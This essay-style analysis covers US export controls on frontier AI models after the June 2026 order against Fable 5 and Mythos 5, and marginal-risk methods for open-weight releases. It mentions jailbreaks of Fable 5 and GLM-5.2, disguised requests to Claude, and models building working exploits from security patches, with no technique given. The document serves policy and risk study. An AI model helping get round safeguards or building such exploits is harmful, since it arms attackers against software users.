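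BIS also tried to deal with foreign companies that train models on rented American computers. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, BIS had earlier acknowledged that its chip rules did not cover rented computing. Under the Diffusion Rule, a cloud company that trained a controlled model for certain foreign-owned customers and handed over the weights risked exporting them illegally. This control would not have affected customers who only sent questions to a hosted model, because they never received the weights.

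On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said officials would not enforce it. BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule.

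This announcement did not legally end the rule, although many accounts treat it as if it did. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, which was still legally in effect although nobody enforced it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that the formal rescission was still pending in mid-2026 and that BIS planned to complete it by the end of September.

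### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to permanent residents.

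Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. There was no precedent for an order covering nearly every foreigner in the world, or for using export controls to restrict access to a model.

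Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a regulation on military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce had not explained why this justified excluding, say, a Norwegian, or which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

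The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had prompted the order. Both said that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated it. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

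Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order kept very little from anyone. Rozenshtein called the facts murky, but they matter to the legal argument. If Fable 5's safeguards worked, most foreign users could not get anything dangerous from it, and the government had little reason to exclude them all.

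The ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Commerce had reversed it by 1 July and that the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order did lasting damage by teaching foreign customers that American models could suddenly become unavailable. They describe the release of GLM-5.2 as Z.ai's answer to the order. Z.ai can't have built the model in a few days, but the timing helped its sales pitch. Within four days of the order, anyone abroad could download GLM-5.2, which was strong at hacking and had weak safeguards, while Americans could not use Fable 5.

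### Whether a hosted answer is an export

Commerce could require a licence only for an export, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. In the letter, Commerce relied on two meanings of "export". One is sending an item out of the country. The other, called a "deemed export", is releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague there may need a licence, even though the designs stay in the country.

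The main argument against the order is that users of a hosted model receive only its answers and never see the weights or the code. BIS's 2016 explanation of "release" supports this argument because it requires that a foreigner's inspection actually reveal the technology. Theoretical or potential access is not enough, and a brief look at a piece of equipment may not be.

BIS also said then that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. Harvard Law Review treats hosted models as similar to cloud computing, which BIS had classified as a service. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing rules did not cover such use.

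One of the exceptions for services requires Americans to get a licence before providing certain services connected with missiles or with biological or chemical weapons in various countries. If an AI company knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme through its chatbot, the government might be able to act under that exception without showing that the company had released its model. The exception would not help Commerce act against ordinary users of Fable 5.

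Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to reply that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory could use it to distil the model. Anthropic has strengthened this argument by publicly accusing Chinese laboratories of doing this.

Harvard Law Review compares using a chatbot with receiving a copy of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, so giving a foreigner in the United States a copy of the object code does not count as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to something like the source. A chatbot user gets even less than the object code, because the program stays on the provider's servers.

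Commerce could object that distillation is more than a theoretical risk if Anthropic's accusations are true. But a successful distiller obtains a different model with some of the same abilities, not the original weights, so it is hard to say that anyone has revealed the original to him. The argument also supports a much narrower order than the one Commerce issued. It might justify requiring a licence for a laboratory that collects millions of answers, but not for a Canadian who asks Fable 5 to correct a letter, because that use doesn't copy the model.

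Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could claim the exemption for published software because its models were widely available. This defence seems weaker. Anybody could subscribe to Fable 5, but subscribers could not obtain the model or pass it on. This helps Anthropic show that it released nothing, but makes it hard to show that it published the model.

Commerce might have had a better chance with a control on the weights themselves. Harvard Law Review considers this unlikely because BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but on GAO's reading the listing for weights was still law in June. Using that listing would have meant enforcing a rule the administration had condemned, and it would not have covered the chatbot's users, who never handle weights.

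The Treasury Department's sanctions powers reach further in some respects, and its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But the law that grants these powers forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include both Fable 5 and its answers.

### When the answer itself is controlled technology

A different theory concerns a model's outputs rather than the model itself. Just Security's essay on outputs argues that an answer can itself be controlled technology. The EAR and ITAR define controlled information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it. A missile guidance design is equally useful to a foreign army either way. Rozenshtein thinks the theory could extend to cyberattacks, because the EAR also cover some equipment and software for carrying them out.

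The Law Reform Institute tested whether chatbots produce such information, working with a specialist who had previously analysed for the State Department which items fall under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several types of defence item, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category.

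They did not build a way to check whether the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a guide, so outsiders can't tell how serious the information was. The result shows that the legal problem is real, but not that a foreign army would have learned anything useful.

A chatbot's answers are not published just because anyone can use the chatbot, since it writes each answer for one person. An answer that only repeats a public web page would still be exempt. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, or work out something new. For example, it might be the first to write down a working attack on an unpatched flaw.

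A user could then post the answer on a public website. By the reasoning BIS gave in 2016, the answer would then count as published and no longer be subject to the EAR, though ITAR would generally be stricter. Posting it wouldn't undo the earlier export to the user.

According to Just Security, the company that develops and runs the model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. The company may still be responsible if a user tricks the model. In civil cases, the government does not have to prove that an exporter meant to break the rules.

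Companies would find this theory hard to comply with. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, while a chatbot answers in seconds. The rules also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A company that refused every question touching on a controlled field would turn away much ordinary work in aviation, electronics and manufacturing. Just Security therefore argues that the government should concentrate on the most dangerous information.

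The theory seems sound for individual answers, but it doesn't support the June order. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce named the two models in its letter but did not identify any controlled information they had produced. Users have at most potential access to answers a model hasn't written yet, and BIS has said that potential access is not release. Under this theory, the government could penalise a company for particular answers, or perhaps require it to block certain subjects, but it could not easily justify switching off everything else the model does.

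### An employee, a chatbot user and a download

The theories give different results for three ordinary situations.

| Situation | If release means receiving the model | If distillation makes access a release | If answers can be controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee in the US works with unpublished weights | Deemed export | Deemed export | Separate deemed export if the model gives the employee controlled information |
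| A foreigner uses a hosted chatbot | No export | Export, even for harmless use | Export only if an answer contains controlled, unpublished information |
| Someone abroad downloads published weights | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Developer probably exports nothing when the user runs the model at home |

A foreign employee's access to weights is the easiest case. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review agree that weights are, or very probably are, technology, so giving the employee access is a release. That does not settle whether the company needs a licence. The Diffusion Rule exempted many regular employees of companies based in approved countries, but Commerce included no such exemption in its June order. Rozenshtein observes that controlling weights could exclude some of the researchers best placed to repair a faulty safeguard.

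Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the order's effect when they say it locked out most of the laboratories' own engineers. They reason that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, but that figure includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, to whom the order did not apply.

Employees may also get controlled information more easily because they may use early versions of a model that have fewer safeguards than the public one. Just Security points to an established remedy, the technology control plan, which universities and defence companies use to screen staff, train them and record who sees what. A laboratory can do this because it knows who its employees are, which is rarely true of its customers.

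The three theories treat the chatbot user differently. The distillation theory covers everyone, including people who ask for recipes. The output theory fits the danger better, but somebody has to examine the answers. On the traditional view there is no export, even when the chatbot gives a foreign criminal a working attack on a bank. This view may well be the best reading of the present rules, but it is hard to defend as policy, which explains why members of Congress wanted a new law.

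Downloading the weights gives the user more than any other form of access, yet under all three theories the EAR do not control published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Weights can still be controlled before publication. A company that sends unpublished weights to a foreign partner for testing is exporting technology, even if it plans to post them a month later, and would have to check whether it needs a licence.

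The exemption does not cover everything people do with a downloaded model. If an engineer in Texas uses one to design a controlled radar part and emails the design abroad, she is exporting the design, and the model's developer has no way of knowing.

### After the order

As of mid-June, the Remote Access Security Act had passed the House but had not become law. If it did, Commerce would no longer have to argue that a chatbot's answer releases the underlying model, at least where the model itself was controlled technology. The bill would probably have little effect on published weights, because people who run their own copies don't need remote access.

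Legion Legaltech, a company affected by the shutdown, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company disputes that hosted access is a release under either the 2018 Act or the EAR, and argues that the models and their answers are informational materials. Commerce's reversal about a week later may have left the court with nothing to decide, since judges often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force. If so, Commerce could apply the same theory to another company without a court having ruled on it.

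The administration meanwhile set up a voluntary system in which the government reviews advanced models before release. Officials presented it to companies in early August, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House did not plan to publish it. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), the system left out open-weight models, although officials told the companies they were considering including them. The government thus asked for reviews only from developers who kept their weights private.

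Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* recounts that some officials also suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The EAR are poorly suited to that purpose. BIS pointed out in 2016 that they contain no import controls, so they would not stop an American from downloading GLM-5.3.

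## What a release adds to what people already have

The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for weaker closed models applied the idea of marginal risk, which developers also use when they decide whether to release a model. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Expected harm without the release depends on the baseline, the term researchers use for what people would use instead. A model can add a great deal compared with a library but nothing compared with a rival model released last month. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk because they are using different baselines.

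### A method from 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for analysing a misuse risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
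5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete, including those on biology and cybersecurity. An incomplete study could still be right, but it could not show by itself that open models had made anything worse. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but their method doesn't always favour release. It led them to conclude that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. Users could adapt such a model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and people had already suffered documented harm.

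Their example from cybersecurity was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers, whether lone hackers, small groups or states, already had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also had an advantage because they needed only one usable flaw, while defenders had to worry about all of them. Companies protected their systems in several layers, ran the same search tools on their own code and paid outsiders who reported flaws.

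For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these used open models. They also expected language models to help defenders, for example by making fuzzers test more of a program. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They assumed that defenders would keep and use their better access to the best tools, and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

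That was a fair reading of the evidence in February 2024, but it is now out of date. In June 2026 a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Talk on a forum is weak evidence of successful attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's findings, includes a stronger result from October. GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Researchers did this, but anybody with the weights could try the same. The assumption about access has held up better, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, but the assumption about the balance between attack and defence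 looks much weaker.

In a brief discussion of biology, Kapoor and colleagues responded to an earlier study showing that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They said the same information was on the internet, and cited two studies in which language models had not significantly improved access to the information an attacker would need. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

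The six steps can be applied to a specific case, such as a novice trying to make a known virus from its published genetic sequence. Without a model, he has textbooks, papers and videos, and would very probably fail. Existing defences include checks on orders for synthetic DNA and the difficulty of the work. Governments could tighten those checks without changing any model, but if the attack succeeded, a vaccine would take far longer to produce than a software patch. The main assumptions are that the novice works alone and that models don't become much better teachers. In 2024 the fourth step had the largest gap, because nobody had run a large trial of whether a model helps novices do the laboratory work.

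### Compared with the internet

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

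The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly what they could offer without their providers' usual restrictions.

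The tasks imitated reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to make the cells produce a virus. The virus was harmless, and laboratories use it to carry genes. Here it carried a gene that makes cells glow green. Participants also practised measuring small volumes of liquid and, at the end, measured RNA. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

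Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. But the AI group did better on some smaller measures. They succeeded more often in cell culture (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the internet group) and about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

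Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect might be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the probability of at least some benefit at roughly 85%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

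The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore makes a dramatic benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't show whether there was a moderate benefit or none.

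The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices are poorly equipped to notice such errors. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the comparison group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavy users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users. The AI and comparison groups both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation.

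The trial is only a starting point for judging later models. Models have improved, some specialised biology systems make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and novices are getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case. The trial was also easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Real attackers would have to do all of this themselves, and the trial didn't measure how much a model would help them.

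### When a model can do the work itself

In biology, a person or a laboratory robot has to handle the cells, but hacking has no such physical step. A model with the right tools can read code, write an attack, run it and correct its mistakes, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

Anthropic measured how often Mythos Preview could turn a security patch into an attack on people who haven't installed it. The model built eight working attacks on its own from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models also built attacks, but fewer, when Anthropic switched off their safeguards.

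Open-weight models can also carry out long attacks, though less reliably. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on the simulated company network, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

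The internet is a reasonable baseline for measuring what a model adds for a novice in a laboratory, but a poor one for a novice hacker. A website can explain an attack, but the reader still has to carry it out, whereas a model may be able to do that for them. For hacking, it makes more sense to compare a new model with other models.

### Compared with other models

To measure how far open models trail closed ones, researchers usually find the most recent closed model that an open one can match and count the months between the two releases.

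In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

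AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less, partly because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long task.

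Epoch AI measured general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which that model would have matched the best model of any kind. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to see how much the scores might vary, and counted the open model as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average gap would be six months.

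For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind. By Epoch's main rule the gap could be shorter, because the margin of error on K2.6's score included newer models' scores.

Two other estimates for hacking fall in the same range. One is from Lyptus Research, which put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

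| Estimate | What the researchers tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus measured the length of the tasks models could complete, in human working time, and found that it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lagged closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open model could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed one. This ratio is more useful than the lag in months, which makes the gap sound smaller when progress is fast.

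The general estimate of four months is probably too low. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't train for, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap. People who run them often use outside hosts to protect their questions, and a host that runs an open model badly will make it look weaker than it is.

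Epoch's index can also be used to compare the models in the laboratory trial, all of which were closed, with open ones. GPT-5, probably the strongest model in the trial, scored 150.0. The open model Kimi K2.6 exceeded that score in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release. If overall scores reflect ability in biology, people could by then download a model at least as helpful as those the trial's participants used. This is a big assumption, because models with similar overall scores can differ considerably in one subject.

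An average score can also hide whether a model has the most dangerous skill. The UK and US evaluators tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for progress towards a working attack. But K3 never achieved full control, meaning the ability to run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An open model may therefore be a few months behind closed models by one measure and still lack the ability that matters most to a criminal. Open models could also gain that ability suddenly. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon they will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

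A lag in months also does not reflect differences in price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at their developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. An open model that can do nothing new may still add to the risk if it makes the same attack much cheaper to repeat.

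### Whether a guarded model is a fair baseline

The British and American evaluators compared K3 with American models whose safeguards were off. This comparison is right for estimating how far ahead defenders with unrestricted access are, but less suitable for estimating what K3 gives a criminal.

How much K3 adds depends on what an attacker can already use. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards previously had GLM-5.2, and with K3 can get six steps further through the company network. One who has stolen access from an approved security company might already have the full ability of a better closed model, so K3 would add only privacy. Most attackers fall between these two cases, like the Iranian spyware developer who had to disguise requests to Claude.

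Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe because it is closed. An analyst should find out how well its safeguards work. The fairest baseline is probably a closed model with its safeguards on, tested by people who try as hard to get around them as a determined attacker would. Turning the safeguards off, as OpenAI's gpt-oss study did for o3, understates what an open release adds for people the safeguards would have stopped. A test that only asks openly malicious questions overstates what the release adds, because it leaves out attackers who keep trying after a refusal.

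Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker before testing. He proposes six characteristics: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, two laboratories can report the marginal risk of similar models and mean different things, because one may have imagined a student with a laptop and the other a state programme. He adds that shared baselines are often hard to establish, which makes the results easy to misread.

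Describing a single attacker is harder for an open release, because everyone receives the model at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. Ordinary users can download versions that a professional team has altered, so a developer that considers only whether ordinary users could alter the model themselves will underestimate what those users gain.

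### When small additions add up

Tse and colleagues recommend basing the scrutiny a model gets on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, including outside audits. One that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.ai, whose own releases it would cover.

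This saves effort on models that add little, but the standard loosens as closed models improve. A model with a given level of hacking skill then falls further below the frontier and so qualifies for lighter checks, although it is as useful to a criminal as before. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by also setting fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, recommending lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and saying that the acceptable level should depend on how well society can defend itself.

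The International AI Safety Report 2026 raises a broader objection, which Tse and colleagues repeat: small increases in risk can build up over successive releases into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. Suppose ten developers in turn release models, and each model raises the risk of some harm by 5% over its level just before. After the tenth release the risk has grown by this factor:

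1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

It is 63% higher than at the start, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added only 5%.

Tests would be unlikely to detect increases this small. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. A 5% relative increase would raise that to about 6.9%. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need around 90,000 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer that tests a few dozen or a few hundred people and reports no significant increase may well be right that the increase is small, but it can't show that there was none.

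The calculation assumes that each release adds to the risk from earlier ones. If ten models have the same abilities and cost the same to run, the first may raise the risk by 5% and the other nine by almost nothing. Defences can also improve. If each release raised the risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 5%, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.5% lower than at the start. So the risk compounds only if new models keep extending what attackers can do and defenders fail to keep up.

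The leading open models of 2026 seem to extend it. K3 went further than GLM-5.2 on both the company network and the browser flaws, and by October GLM-5.3 led Epoch's index of hacking skills among open models. It is harder to say whether defences are improving as quickly. A practical response would be to compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival. A developer could then report that its model adds little to what was available last month but a great deal to what was available in January 2025. Tse and colleagues suggest something similar, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

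Developers can reply that their own restraint may not change the total risk. If one of the ten holds back and the others go ahead, the risk still rises by 55%. If another company later releases an equivalent model, the risk rises by the full 63%, only somewhat later. Zhang notes that competition between companies and between countries discourages any single developer from holding back. He also thinks present testing methods don't give developers enough confidence in the results to justify doing so.

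This may correctly describe one company's position. But all ten developers can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the risk rises by 63%. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, that researchers should choose the policy they would want their whole field to adopt, is meant for this kind of situation. The reply is therefore a better argument for an agreement among developers than for releasing everything.

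It is also weaker when only a few developers have models close to the best available, as with hacking in mid-2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in that field when Z.ai released it in June. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, attackers who wanted an open model could have used DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's company network. They would have waited about six weeks for a better one, until Moonshot published K3's weights, and longer if Moonshot had kept those private too.

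## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

If Z.ai had kept the weights of GLM-5.2 private, defenders who wanted a strong open model would have had to wait along with attackers. Withholding a model improves security if it delays attackers more than defenders, or if it prevents enough other misuse to make up for a longer delay for defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these effects using a mathematical model.

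### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people a release affects into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. They may steal the weights, distil a hosted version, buy access through a middleman or wait for a comparable foreign release. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but wouldn't go to that much trouble. Defenders, the many independent organisations and volunteers who repair and protect software, often have fewer ways of finding a substitute than a state does.

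The developer already has the model and chooses one of four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or limits who can have it.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model for a set period before everyone gets the weights.
- Immediate open weights with safeguards.
- Immediate open weights with almost no safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. Safeguards on an open model therefore deter only opportunists, and they also hinder some legitimate work.

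Commey assumes that under controlled access, attackers and defenders each search for a substitute, and that a group's chance of finding one in any given week stays the same however long it has searched. Each group has a yearly rate, λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline case, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait just over a year on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Two routes that would each take two years on average take one year together, because the group needs only one of them to work.

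### What release adds for each group

By time *t*, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). An immediate release raises that probability to 1. The capability that release adds is therefore:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, λ is the group's rate of finding substitutes, and *t* is the number of years since the decision. The term e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. If *q* is 1 for everyone, Commey's baseline rates give these gains:

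| Group | Rate | Gain after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

After a year, release adds more capability for defenders than for sophisticated attackers, because more of the attackers than the defenders would have found another model by then. Opportunists gain almost the whole capability no matter how much time has passed, because they would never have looked for a substitute.

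The order of the top two rows depends on the assumption that the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. In his full calculations, Commey makes it more useful to attackers (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (*q* = 0.95). Attackers then gain more for roughly the first seven months, but after one year the gains are 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Two analysts who agree on every number could therefore disagree about who benefits most if one looks three months ahead and the other a year.

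Commey also adds up each group's access over all future time, counting later years for less. Under controlled access, a group's total is:

discounted years of access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

At the baseline discount rate of ρ = 0.35, attackers have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90. By this measure, withholding leaves whichever group finds substitutes faster with an advantage in access. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and after a year release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders.

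### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

A gain in capability is not the same as a gain in welfare. To decide whether release is worthwhile at a given date, Commey compares the two sides of this expression:

v × (defenders' gain)  against  h₁ × (sophisticated attackers' gain) + h₂ × (opportunists' gain) + L

Here *v* is how much protection defenders get from a unit of capability, *h₁* and *h₂* are how much harm each kind of attacker does with one, and *L* is the expected loss from being unable to recall the model's weights. Nobody knows these values, but made-up ones show how much the result depends on them. If *v*, *h₁* and *h₂* are all 1, then after a year release brings a benefit of 0.50 and a harm of 1.39 plus *L*, with opportunists accounting for about 1 of that harm. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm with the same model, the total harm falls to 0.49 plus *L*, which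 is almost equal to the benefit if *L* is small.

If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding cannot reduce what the state can do, so the state's term drops out of the comparison. In the invented example, this leaves 0.50 against 0.10 plus *L*. Withholding would then make sense only if opportunists or the permanence of the release were a serious enough problem by themselves.

In the full model, Commey also includes benefits such as privacy and competition, and treats a large capability gap between attackers and defenders as disproportionately harmful. In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

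He then calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the rates, the amount of misuse and the benefits of access. Each of the four policies was best for at least one combination.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, especially when attackers find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
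| Defender-first window | Higher misuse, but large benefits from eventual wide access | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Severe misuse and attackers who find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

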